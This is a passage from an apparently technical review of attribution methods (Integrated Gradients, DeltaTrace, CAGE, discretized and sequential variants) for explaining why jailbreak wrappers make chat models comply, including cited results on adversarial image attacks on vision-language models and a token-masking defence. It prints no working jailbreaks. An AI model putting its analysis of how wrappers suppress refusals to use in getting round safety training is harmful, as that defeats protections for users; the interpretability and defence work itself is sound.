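After 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the original model's replies were still not judged harmful, so the opening is a good but not decisive predictor. In the retrained model it predicts very little. If a wrapper raises the chance of a certain five-token opening from 1% to 90% in both models, the target score rises by log 90, or 4.5, in both, and the heat maps could look identical. But if the rates in the table carried over, the chance of a harmful reply that begins this way would be about 38% in the original model and 2.5% in the retrained one.

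The opposite failure is a reply that starts with a warning or an apology and then complies. The HarmBench autograder would still classify it as a jailbreak. But the affirmative phrase may have been unlikely throughout, in which case the scores would explain a phrase the model never produced. A wrapper that asks for a story or a piece of code causes the same problem, since the harmful reply will open like a story or code. It makes sense to read the actual reply first and use its opening as the target instead of a stock phrase.

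Since Llama-2's release in 2023, developers have looked for ways to make safety training affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens more strongly than a standard one at nearly every position. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, though they appear mainly when software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A target based on the first few tokens cannot capture a reaction that develops later. As this kind of training spreads, affirmative openings will probably become a worse proxy for jailbreak success.

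### The whole reply

The analyst can instead take the complete harmful reply y₁, ..., y_L, feed it back to the model, and add up the log-probability of every token given the prompt and the reply so far:

F(x) = Σₜ₌₁ᴸ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this target. It compares the real prompt with one in which end-of-sequence markers replace the tokens under study, and divides the difference into signed scores that add up to it, as IG scores do. Unlike IG, it needs no blended inputs, only a run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope at each operation with the slope of the straight line between the values from the two runs. Liang and colleagues tested it on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. On ten of them, deleting the tokens it ranked highest lowered the reply's probability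 faster than deleting those ranked highest by any of six other methods. IG was not among the six, and none of the tasks involved jailbreaks.

Using the whole reply as the target avoids assuming how compliance begins, but it explains why the model produced this exact text, which is a broader question than why the text is harmful. For example, if a wrapper raises the log-probability of the opening words by 6 in total, and the request raises that of 300 later words by 0.1 each because it names their topic, the request scores 30 and the wrapper 6. Both scores are correct, but they are of little help in explaining how the refusal was avoided. The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that this dilution is common, since the later tokens of a harmful answer were about as likely before safety training as after it.

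*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* averages the log-probabilities over the reply instead of summing them. This makes replies of different lengths easier to compare, but it doesn't reduce the dilution, because it divides every token's score by the same number. Restricting the sum to the opening or to one harmful passage helps more, as does subtracting the log-probability of a typical refusal of similar length.

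### A judge's score

What a safety engineer cares about is whether the reply is harmful, so the most direct target is the score J that a judge would give, averaged over the replies that the model might write:

F(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × J(y)

This target credits harmful replies however they are worded. The difficulty is that the software picks discrete tokens before the judge sees anything, so no gradient runs back from the judge to the prompt. There is a standard way around this, because the gradient of F can be rewritten as

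∇F(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × J(y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

The analyst can estimate this sum by sampling replies, having the judge score each one, and weighting each reply's gradient by its score. IG requires this sampling at every step of the path, so with 50 steps and 100 replies per step, one prompt needs 5,000 scored replies. Many of them would come from blended inputs close to the baseline, where the model may write nonsense that no judge can grade sensibly.

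Methods that edit the prompt and use only the resulting text avoid the gradient problem. JailNewsBench, covered in a later section, attributes a judge's score, so the judge's errors affect the attributions. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* also scores edited prompts by how similar the new reply is to the original. This suits summaries better than jailbreaks, because a reply that is still harmful but written in a different style may count as a large change.

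### When the attack and the normal reply begin alike

First-token targets have one more weakness, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, call token alignment. They study models that read images as well as text, and attackers who alter an image so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The model turns the image into a series of embeddings, called image tokens, and the researchers want to find the few that carry the attack. A cheap method is to take the gradient of the first reply token's probability and measure its length for each image token. But the model may begin with the same token, such as "I", for both the clean image and the altered one. In that case, Zhang and colleagues show that

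∇ log p(t₁ | altered image) = ∇ log p(t₁ | clean image) + O(ε)

Here t₁ is the shared first token, ε limits how far the attack moves the image's embeddings, and O(ε) is a remainder that shrinks in proportion to ε. The gradient therefore mostly reflects what ordinarily leads the model to write "I". The proof assumes that the model gave this token a probability close to 1 before the attack, which makes the gradient on the clean image close to zero, another case of saturation.

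The proof doesn't carry over directly to text, where a wrapper of 200 words is not a small change to the prompt. Completeness gives a similar warning for IG, though. Suppose the baseline is the bare request, padded to the right length, and the probability of "I" is 0.97 when the model refuses and 0.95 when the jailbreak works. The scores then have to add up to log(0.95/0.97), or −0.02, even though the model's behaviour has reversed. Some tokens may still get large scores that cancel, but those scores explain the word "I". One repair is to move the contrast to the first position d at which the harmful reply y and a refusal r differ:

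F(x) = log p(y_d | x, y₁, ..., y_{d−1}) − log p(r_d | x, y₁, ..., y_{d−1})

For replies that begin "I can" and "I cannot", d is 2. This is a small extension of Yin and Neubig's contrast, but none of the studies discussed here tried it on jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues chose a different repair. Let h₁ be the hidden state from which the model computes the first token's logits, meaning the list of numbers that the last layer produces at that position. They score image token j, with embedding eⱼ, by how strongly it affects the length of h₁:

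sⱼ = ‖ ∇_{eⱼ} ‖h₁‖₂ ‖₂

They prove that this gives nearly the same ranking as the gradient for the whole harmful reply, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the direction in h₁ that matters for the rest of the reply is h₁'s own direction. Another is that the image affects later tokens mainly through h₁. The second assumption is doubtful for a standard transformer, where later positions attend directly to the image tokens and the states of earlier layers, and the last layer's output is used only to compute the logits.

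The experiments show more persuasively than the proof that the attacks depended on few tokens. When Zhang and colleagues replaced runs of neighbouring image tokens with zeros, most runs made no difference to the ASR, but a few narrow ones made it collapse. They then built a defence that zeroes the 5% of image tokens with the highest sⱼ. Against one family of attacks, it cut the average ASR from 90.5% to 0% on Qwen2-VL, from 99.1% to 1.6% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.6% to 1.3% on LLaVA-v1.5. It was less effective against three jailbreaks that altered the text as well as the image, cutting their ASRs from 98.2% to 24.6%, from 99.1% to 10.0% and from 30.9% to 20.9%.

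Only one of their experiments isolates the choice of target. It compares the ASR that remains after masking the tokens picked by each score:

| Score used to pick the tokens | First tokens differ | First tokens match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first token's logit | 0.91% | 30.91% |
| Gradient of the hidden state's length | 0.91% | 24.55% |

The problem is clearly real, since the defence was far weaker when the first tokens matched. The proposed solution recovers only a small part of the loss. The percentages are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 trials per cell. If so, the two methods differ by seven trials. An analyst could use ‖h₁‖₂ as the target score for IG, and completeness would hold. But the signs of the attributions would be hard to interpret, because a change in the length of a hidden state is neither compliance nor refusal. Fisher and Temperature Scopes, covered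 later with the tests on language models, also avoid picking a single output token.

### Influence through the model's own words

A prompt token can affect a late word of the reply directly or through the words the model generated in between. When the analyst holds the reply fixed, IG captures the prompt's effect on the model's internal states at every position of the reply, but not its effect on which words the model generated there. This loses nothing when the target is the whole reply, because the log-probability of the full text is exactly the sum of its tokens' conditional log-probabilities. But when the target is only part of the reply, such as the paragraph that contains dangerous instructions, the scores miss the prompt's effect through earlier words. After a page of compliance, the model might generate that paragraph almost regardless of the jailbreak wrapper, so the wrapper would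 get a low score even though it made the paragraph possible.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, starts from any attribution method that can score all earlier tokens, including those of the reply. It runs that method once for each generated token and collects the scores in a table, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales each row so that it adds up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's direct influence that comes from token j. The total influence is

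Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + ...

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct influence, A² covers routes through one intermediate token, A³ covers routes through two, and so on.

Suppose a jailbroken reply consists of an agreement followed by a harmful sentence. The wrapper accounts for 0.8 of the influence on the agreement, and the request for 0.2. For the harmful sentence, the shares are 0.1 for the wrapper, 0.3 for the request and 0.6 for the agreement. If we count only direct influence, the request matters three times as much as the wrapper for the harmful sentence. Adding the influence that passes through the agreement raises the wrapper's share to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the request's to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the wrapper matters more.

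Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five underlying methods, including IG with 20 steps and a baseline of end-of-sequence embeddings. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant sentences, and the researchers measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that received a fair share of the attribution. CAGE beat the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. IG made modest gains on the smaller models, where its coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 for Llama and from 0.382 to 0.414 for Qwen. Its coverage fell slightly on the two larger models, from 0.160 to 0.151 and from 0.582 to 0.580.

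They also deleted sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the output's probability fell. CAGE improved every method on every model and dataset in this test, but the choice of underlying method often mattered more. On multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, CAGE improved IG's score from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better), while sentence removal without CAGE scored 0.341. The comparison somewhat favours removal, because the test deletes sentences just as that method does.

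For jailbreaks, the main drawback of CAGE is that it discards negative scores. In the toy prompt from the previous section, where the request scored −0.5 and the wrapper 1.5, CAGE would record 0 and 1, so the scores would no longer show that the request pushed the model towards refusal. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the signs, without the rescaling, and found that values exploded and oscillated as they passed along the graph. CAGE also takes a lot of compute with IG because, like Captum's wrapper, it needs a separate set of scores for each reply token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which follows indirect influence back through a limited number of steps.

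### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, which makes the target harder to choose. The first token they produce belongs to the reasoning and may well be the same for harmful and harmless requests, so a first-token target runs into the token alignment problem. The first token of the answer is little better if the analyst holds the reasoning fixed. Once the reasoning has ended in a decision to help, an agreeable opening is nearly certain whatever the prompt contains, so the prompt tokens' scores add up to very little. Those scores correctly describe what the prompt added after the reasoning was in place, but most people will want to know what led the model to decide to help.

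Liang and colleagues include the reasoning, the answer and the end-of-sequence marker in one target. This covers the model's decision, but the few words that determine it can be lost among thousands of others. An alternative is to first find the sentence of the reasoning that determined the decision, then use its log-probability as the target for IG. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for the first step, AttriCoT, which estimates how much each unit of the reasoning affects the log-probability of later units. It doesn't need gradients, and the number of model runs grows linearly with the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of the methods it was compared with.

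Neither study tested jailbreaks. Both explain a single recorded chain of reasoning, but the same prompt may lead a model to the same harmful answer through different reasoning on another run. To explain the prompt's effect in general, an analyst would have to sample several chains and check whether the same tokens receive the highest attribution scores each time.

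## What should the jailbreak prompt be compared with?

After choosing a target score, the analyst has to choose a baseline, x′. IG scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* likens using a baseline to the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For image models, the paper uses a black image as the natural way to represent the cause's absence. A prompt has no obvious equivalent, and an analyst might want the baseline to leave out either the jailbreak's wrapper or its request.

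The analyst therefore has to decide which tokens to replace and what to replace them with. Most of the studies below are about what to use as the replacement, but for jailbreaks the choice of which tokens to replace probably matters more.

### Keeping the request and replacing the wrapper

In the earlier toy model, the log-odds of complying were s = −2r + 3rw, where r and w are the presence of the request and the wrapper. With a baseline of (0, 0), s rises from 0 to 1, and IG gives the request −0.5 and the wrapper 1.5. These scores explain why the model is more likely to comply than it would be with an empty prompt, but most people want to know why it complied with a request it would otherwise have refused.

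The baseline for that question is (1, 0), the request without the wrapper. Along the path, r stays at 1 and w rises from 0 to 1. The slope for the wrapper is 3r, which is now 3 at every point, so the wrapper scores 3. The request is the same at both ends, so it scores 0. The total is 3, which matches the rise in s from −2 to 1.

| Baseline (r, w) | Question | s at the baseline | Request | Wrapper | Total |
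|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Why is compliance likelier than with an empty prompt? | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Why did the model comply when it refuses the bare request? | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | What did the request add to the wrapper? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model and the prompt are the same in all three rows, but the request's score is negative, zero or positive depending on the baseline. The wrapper's score doubles from the first row to the second because it includes all of the interaction, 3rw, rather than half of it. Scores from different rows shouldn't be added, because the 3 in the second row and the 1 in the third both include the full interaction and their sum would count it twice.

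With the request-preserving baseline, unlike with the zero baseline, the wrapper's score equals the effect of deleting it. This follows from completeness, because if only the wrapper's tokens differ from the baseline, their scores must add up to the target score on the jailbreak minus the target score on the request with a neutral wrapper. An analyst can get that total from two forward passes, without gradients. IG also divides the total among the wrapper's tokens, but that division still doesn't predict the effect of deleting a single token. In the earlier example with two interchangeable halves of a wrapper, this baseline gives each half a score of 0.5, but deleting either one alone changes nothing.

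If the baseline keeps the request and replaces only the wrapper, every token of the request scores zero because the analyst held it fixed, which doesn't show that the token was irrelevant. To find out which words of the request affected the model's response, the analyst needs a second run that keeps the wrapper and replaces the request. This separation isn't possible when the attacker has translated or encoded the request, because there is no wrapper to remove. The plain request could in principle serve as the baseline, but its tokens don't line up with those of the rewritten version, so IG would interpolate between unrelated pieces of text.

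### Keeping the chat template

A baseline of all zeros replaces the system prompt and the formatting markers as well as the jailbreak prompt. The scores then account for the difference in the model's output between a whole conversation and no conversation, and much of the total may go to the markers that indicate where the model's reply should begin.

Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, a study of models that read both images and text. They asked the models to rate how concrete English words are, with or without an accompanying picture. For the IG baseline, they kept the template and special tokens, replaced the user's text with padding tokens (or end-of-sequence tokens if the model had no padding token), and replaced the picture with a black one. Their example was the word "nature", which people rate at 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. With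 a plain white picture, Qwen2.5-VL answered 3, and the image accounted for 0.2% of the absolute attribution. With a photograph from Wikimedia, it answered 5, and the image's share was 9.9%.

This result comes from one word and only eight integration steps. The target was the logit of whichever answer the model gave, so one set of scores explains a "3" and the other a "5", and the two shares are not strictly comparable. The baseline design is still worth copying. For a jailbreak, though, replacing the user's entire message also removes the request, as in the first row of the table above. A baseline for explaining why the refusal failed has to keep the template, the system prompt and the request.

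### What to put in the wrapper's place

There are several candidates for the replacement, and each gives "absence" a different meaning.

| Replacement | What "absence" means | Did a typical chat model meet it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A row of zeros | No. It is not the embedding of any ordinary token. |
| Padding token | An empty slot | Usually only where the software hid it from the model. |
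| End-of-sequence token | The text is over | Yes, at the end of a text, but not in long runs. |
| Mask token | A word that the model can't see | No. Only models that learn by filling in hidden words have one. |
| Mean embedding | An average word | No. The average of many embeddings is not a word. |
| Random or neutral text | Some other words | Yes, for each token. For ordinary prose, the sequence is familiar too. |

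*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking that the target score at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions divide up F(x) and the reader can ignore the baseline. This advice suits probability targets. Log-odds of zero mean that compliance and refusal are equally likely, and a log-probability of zero means certainty. With a request-preserving baseline, the log-odds of compliance should be clearly negative, since the model is supposed to refuse.

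The zero embedding can look neutral and pass the check merely because it gives the model nothing to compute with. In models built like Llama, whose layers add no constant terms, an all-zero input stays zero through every layer. All the logits are then zero, and so is the difference between the complying and refusing logits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token has a probability of 1/128,000, which is a log-probability of −11.8. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that IG highlighted no discernible pattern in a question-answering example, and speculates that a zero baseline doesn't suit word embeddings. That may be right, but the lack of a visible pattern only makes the scores less plausible, and they could still have been faithful.

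Padding sounds like the natural choice, since it exists to fill empty space. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also argues against padding, but suggests nearly the opposite reason, which is that training may have changed the embedding. Neither account gives any reason to expect it to be neutral. The second paper measured a model's output on inputs made up only of padding tokens or only of mask tokens:

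| Input made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask output settles near zero from 25 tokens on, but the padding output never does. A baseline that seems neutral at one length may not be neutral at another, which matters when wrappers differ greatly in length.

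### Models with a trained state of missing information

Another objection applies to almost everything in the list. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that asking what would happen if a token were absent is meaningful only if the model has learned how a missing token is represented. Otherwise, the model is extrapolating at the baseline, and the scores partly reflect how it reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

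Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. Its training replaces a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to fill them in. The mask token therefore comes to represent missing information, and Madsen and colleagues use it as their IG baseline. Autoregressive models learn to predict the next token from unbroken text, so they never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. Most chat models are autoregressive, so the objection applies to most jailbreak research.

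The argument seems sound for the baseline itself, but it doesn't cover the blends of mask and word embeddings from which IG takes most of its gradients. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the mask embedding to the real token as made up of states that the model trained on. But as they describe the training, each input token was either a mask or a word, never a blend of, say, 40% of one and 60% of the other.

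Some evidence also suggests that a trained mask token doesn't guarantee better scores. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The model is based on RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in masked words. They kept the special tokens at the beginning and end of each text and replaced the rest with zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the mean embedding. They ran IG with 300 steps on 4,735 tweets and sentences, and measured how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words and when they kept only those words.

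The baseline had only a weak effect on these two tests. Zero, padding and the mean were practically equivalent, and the mask was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin. The zero baseline also gave the output closest to zero at almost every text length, while the mean gave the highest outputs. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore preferred the zero baseline.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the most important thing were that the model had learned in training to treat the baseline as missing input. It may be because RoBERTa's training hides only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a text made entirely of masks is also unfamiliar to it. Steerling-8B, by contrast, was trained on some blocks that were almost completely masked. The mask baseline also had the smallest completeness gap of the four, meaning its integral was the most accurate, yet its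 scores were the least faithful. The result is a reason to test the mask token before trusting it. But it is weak evidence about which baseline is best for a long prompt to a chat model, because the texts were short (at most 64 tokens in the largest set) and the model produces a rating instead of a reply.

The bare request, with no jailbreak wrapper, is a familiar input for an autoregressive chat model. Safety training includes many harmful requests with nothing around them, so the model has learned how to respond to them. However, the bare request is too short to use as the baseline without changes.

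### Matching lengths and positions

IG subtracts the baseline from the input row by row, so both tables of embeddings need the same number of rows. If a 20-token request follows a 200-token wrapper, the baseline needs 200 filler rows, with the request still in rows 201 to 220. If the request moved to the top, IG would blend its embeddings with those of the wrapper, and the request would no longer cancel out in the subtraction.

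The attention mask, the standard way to make a model ignore padding, can't help here. It blocks other positions from reading the padded ones, so if it stays on along the path, nothing in the first 200 rows can affect the reply and every wrapper token scores zero. If the analyst leaves it off, the model reads the padding as real input, which training normally prevents. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested ten chat models and found that padding read this way shifts a model's internal states and can affect whether it refuses. Rows of zeros also differ from absent rows because they still take a share of the model's attention.

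The filler can therefore weaken the refusal by itself. Suppose the log-odds of complying are −2 for the bare request, −0.5 for the request after 200 filler tokens, and 1 for the jailbreak. The wrapper's scores will add up to 1.5 instead of 3, because the filler had already raised the log-odds by 1.5. Running the bare request without filler reveals this, which the scores alone don't show.

Neutral text, such as a passage from an encyclopedia cut to 200 tokens, is less likely to confuse the model. It has a different drawback, which is that IG compares each wrapper token with whatever word happens to stand in the same row of the passage. The 37th token of the wrapper might get a high score partly because the 37th token of the passage is unusual. Averaging over K different passages reduces this effect and preserves completeness in the form

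Σᵢ (average score of token i) = F(x) − (1/K) × Σₖ F(x′ₖ)

where x′ₖ is the baseline with the k-th passage. With 10 passages and 50 steps, this takes 500 gradient calculations. An analyst can also narrow the question by choosing the passages. If the wrapper is a role-play frame, harmless role-play frames of the same length would show what this one has that ordinary role-play lacks.

### Running several baselines

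No study has settled which baseline is right for jailbreaks. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically and tells students to justify and report it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also varies other settings, comparing eight versions of IG that combine two baselines, two numbers of steps and two target scores. The following procedure is reasonable for a jailbreak with a separate wrapper.

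1. Write down the question and the tokens to hold fixed. To ask why a refusal failed, these are the template, the system prompt and the request.
2. Choose at least three replacements for the wrapper, for example zeros, end-of-sequence tokens and a set of neutral passages.
3. Compute the target score for the jailbreak, for the bare request and for every baseline, and report them all. Have the model write a reply from each baseline and read it. If the model doesn't refuse there, the baseline does not fit the question.
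4. Run IG for each baseline and check the completeness gap each time. In the RoBERTa comparison, padding and the mean embedding had larger gaps than zeros or the mask for the same number of steps.
5. Measure how far the rankings of the wrapper's tokens agree. Leave out the tokens held fixed, because they score zero every time and would make the agreement look better than it is.

A common measure for the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. If no two tokens tie, it is

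ρ = 1 − 6 × Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tokens and dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five tokens rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with one baseline and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 with another, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

In a long wrapper, most tokens have scores near zero and their order is mostly noise, which can lower ρ even when the top tokens agree. Counting the tokens that appear in both top tens also helps. For a wrapper of 200 tokens, two random top tens would share 0.5 tokens on average, so an overlap of seven or eight is far more than expected by chance. Neither measure has an agreed cut-off.

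Disagreement between baselines means different things depending on which ones disagree. The toy request scored −0.5 with the zero baseline and 0 with the request-preserving baseline, and both scores are correct because the baselines define different comparisons. But zeros, end-of-sequence tokens and neutral passages in the same 200 rows are all meant to provide the same comparison. If a phrase ranks first with one of them and fiftieth with the others, its high score probably reflects the filler more than the jailbreak.

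## Does the path from baseline to prompt distort the scores?

Once the analyst has chosen a target and a baseline, completeness fixes the sum of the IG scores, but how that sum divides among the tokens depends on the path. IG follows a straight line from baseline to prompt, and every input between the two blends their embeddings. No token in the vocabulary has a blended embedding, so no text could produce these inputs. They are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, and the gradients there may have little to do with how the model handles text.

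### Same endpoints, different scores

In the earlier toy model, the log-odds of complying were s = −2r + 3rw, where r and w are the presence of the request and the wrapper. If the path starts from (0, 0) and adds the wrapper first, the wrapper's slope is 3r = 0, so it scores 0. The request is then added with w = 1, so its slope is −2 + 3 = 1 and it scores 1. If the path adds the request first, the request's slope is −2 and it scores −2. The wrapper then has a slope of 3 and scores 3.

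| Path | Request | Wrapper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper first, then request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request first, then wrapper | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Straight line | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. The straight-line scores equal the average of the scores from the other two paths, but only because the interaction here is a simple product. For the earlier function min(x₁, x₂), the straight-line scores differed from that average.

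Keeping the request in the baseline removes part of this freedom, because the wrapper's scores then sum to 3 on any path. The path still affects how the 3 is divided among the wrapper's tokens. If the wrapper has two interchangeable halves, a path that adds one half first gives that half the full score instead of splitting the score equally.

### How normalisation squeezes the change into the first steps

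A zero baseline causes a further problem in models that rescale their vectors. Language models usually apply a step called RMSNorm to the input of every layer and again before computing the logits, as *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, written rms(x), and multiplies the result by learned weights γ:

RMSNorm(x) = γ × x / √(rms(x)² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. What follows is a derivation from this formula, not a published result.

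On the straight line from a zero baseline, the embedding at α is αx. The first normalisation turns it into

RMSNorm(αx) = γ × (x / rms(x)) × u / √(1 + u²), with u = α × rms(x) / √ε

Only the factor u / √(1 + u²) depends on α. It rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.71 at α = √ε / rms(x), then flattens out just below 1. With the illustrative values rms(x) = 0.02 and ε = 0.000001, it reaches 0.71 at α = 0.05 and 0.89 at α = 0.1. The first layer's normalised input is therefore close to its full-prompt value by a tenth of the way along the path, and it changes little over the rest.

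Twenty evenly spaced steps put hardly any points on the part of the path where the factor rises. The table shows what share of that rise a 20-step sum recovers.

| rms(x) | α at which the factor reaches 0.71 | Right-endpoint sum | Midpoint sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 51% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5% | 27% |

The midpoint rule copes with the smaller embeddings but not with the larger ones.

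This covers only one normalisation step. A transformer also carries αx past each layer without normalising it, and that part of the signal changes along the whole path. The percentages are therefore not predictions for any real chat model.

Published evidence from a related case supports this. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that, with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, the IG sum for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, tends to zero as ε does. The exact integral doesn't vanish, because completeness holds for every positive ε. The sum misses the change in output because, as ε shrinks, that change becomes concentrated between the baseline and the first sampled point.

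Mehri and colleagues experimented on image models. In a large vision transformer, they hid image patches in order of their scores and measured how fast the predictions deteriorated. IG with 50 steps scored 35.9 (higher is better), gradient times input scored 33.9, and a random order scored 29.5. They also tried a version of gradient times input that treats the denominator in LayerNorm as a constant when computing gradients, among other corrections. It scored 40.5 with a single backward pass. In that model, at least, correcting the gradient helped more than averaging it along a path.

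An analyst can check for the problem by looking up ε in the model's configuration, measuring the rms of the prompt's embeddings, and comparing √ε / rms(x) with the step size. A large completeness gap is another warning sign, because the sum leaves out any change that the steps miss. Captum's default rule places its points more densely near both ends of the path, which should help. A baseline made of real tokens mostly avoids the problem, because the path no longer starts at zero. For example, if the embeddings of a token and its replacement are equally long and at right angles, their midpoint still has 71% of that length.

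### Paths that stay near real words

Another approach is to change the path so that the model never receives such strange blends. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a path whose points lie close to the embeddings of real words. Their method, Discretized IG, builds the path for each word backwards, from the real embedding w to the baseline w′, in m steps:

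1. Find the words whose embeddings are nearest to w, and pick one of them as an anchor.
2. Go through the numbers in the anchor's embedding. Keep each one that lies between the corresponding numbers of w and w′. Replace the others with a value 1/m of the way from w to w′.
3. Use the result as the next point on the path. Then search again, starting from the anchor.
4. When the path is complete, multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point, number by number, and add up the products.

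For example, suppose w is (0.8, −0.4), the baseline is (0, 0) and m is 10. If the anchor is (0.6, 0.1), the 0.6 stays because it lies between 0 and 0.8. The 0.1 doesn't lie between −0.4 and 0, so −0.36 replaces it, and the next point is (0.6, −0.36). Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for picking the anchor. One picks the neighbour that step 2 would move least, and the other picks the one with the fewest numbers to replace.

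The chain-rule proof of completeness works for any reasonable path, so Discretized IG keeps completeness and implementation invariance in theory, but it loses symmetry. Unlike IG's signed token scores, its scores also depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the embedding space can change which coordinate values lie between two others, and so change the path.

Adding steps usually reduces IG's completeness gap, but in Discretized IG it makes the path longer, and Sanyal and Ren found that the gap grew. They instead insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9% on one model, although the scores did slightly worse in a deletion test.

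That test was their main evidence. They took three classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) that label film reviews as positive or negative, replaced the highest-scoring 20% of words with padding, and measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted label, where a more negative change is better. Across three datasets, Discretized IG generally beat IG, except with RoBERTa on the IMDB reviews.

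It is less clear that staying near the right words explains the improvement. Sanyal and Ren tested a variant that drew the anchors at random from the entire vocabulary. On IMDB with DistilBERT, it scored −0.834, compared with −0.878 for the best version and −0.446 for IG, so it achieved about 90% of the gain without searching for neighbours. They take this as a sign that being close to any real word helps. But across nine model and dataset combinations, the correlation between the test score and the average distance to the nearest word ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.32.

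Each anchor in Discretized IG depends on the previous one, so the points can bunch together or stray from the straight line. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* instead marks evenly spaced points on the line, searches for a real word near each one, and adjusts that word's embedding as in step 2. The extra searches make it slower than both IG and Discretized IG. It should also satisfy completeness, but the median gap in the paper's tests was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with the usual threshold of 5%.

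In the same tests, the gap for Discretized IG ranged from 30% to 110%. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it was 33%, whereas Sanyal and Ren report 3.7% with the same amount of midpoint insertion. The two papers may define the percentage differently. Anyone who uses either method should compute the gap for their own prompts.

### Moving one word at a time

Both methods still move every word at once, so an intermediate prompt can mean something quite different from the original. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* describes a method that changes only one word at a time:

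1. Take the real prompt and replace word i alone with the mask token.
2. Integrate the gradient along the straight line from the mask token to word i, keeping all the other words at their real values.
3. Add up the results over the word's embedding numbers to get its score.
4. Repeat for every word, then divide all the scores by a common factor.

For a text of N words, Sequential IG takes N times as long as ordinary IG. A 200-token wrapper with 50 steps would need 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. The paper recommends fewer steps for long texts. With 10 steps per word, Sequential IG still did better on BERT than ordinary IG given the same computing time.

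Completeness holds for each word separately. Before the rescaling in step 4, the score of word i is

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

The right-hand side needs no gradients. Apart from error in approximating the integral, Sequential IG gives the same ranking as masking one word at a time and recording the drop in the target score. For the 200-token wrapper, masking takes 201 forward passes, compared with 20,000 passes in total for Sequential IG.

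Like one-at-a-time deletion, Sequential IG therefore gives both halves of a redundant wrapper a score of 0. It also counts interactions more than once, so its scores in the toy model, 1 and 3, add up to 4 instead of 1. The same mismatch occurs on BERT, where the sum of its scores with 50 steps differed from the total change by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.304 for IG.

### A better path or a better baseline?

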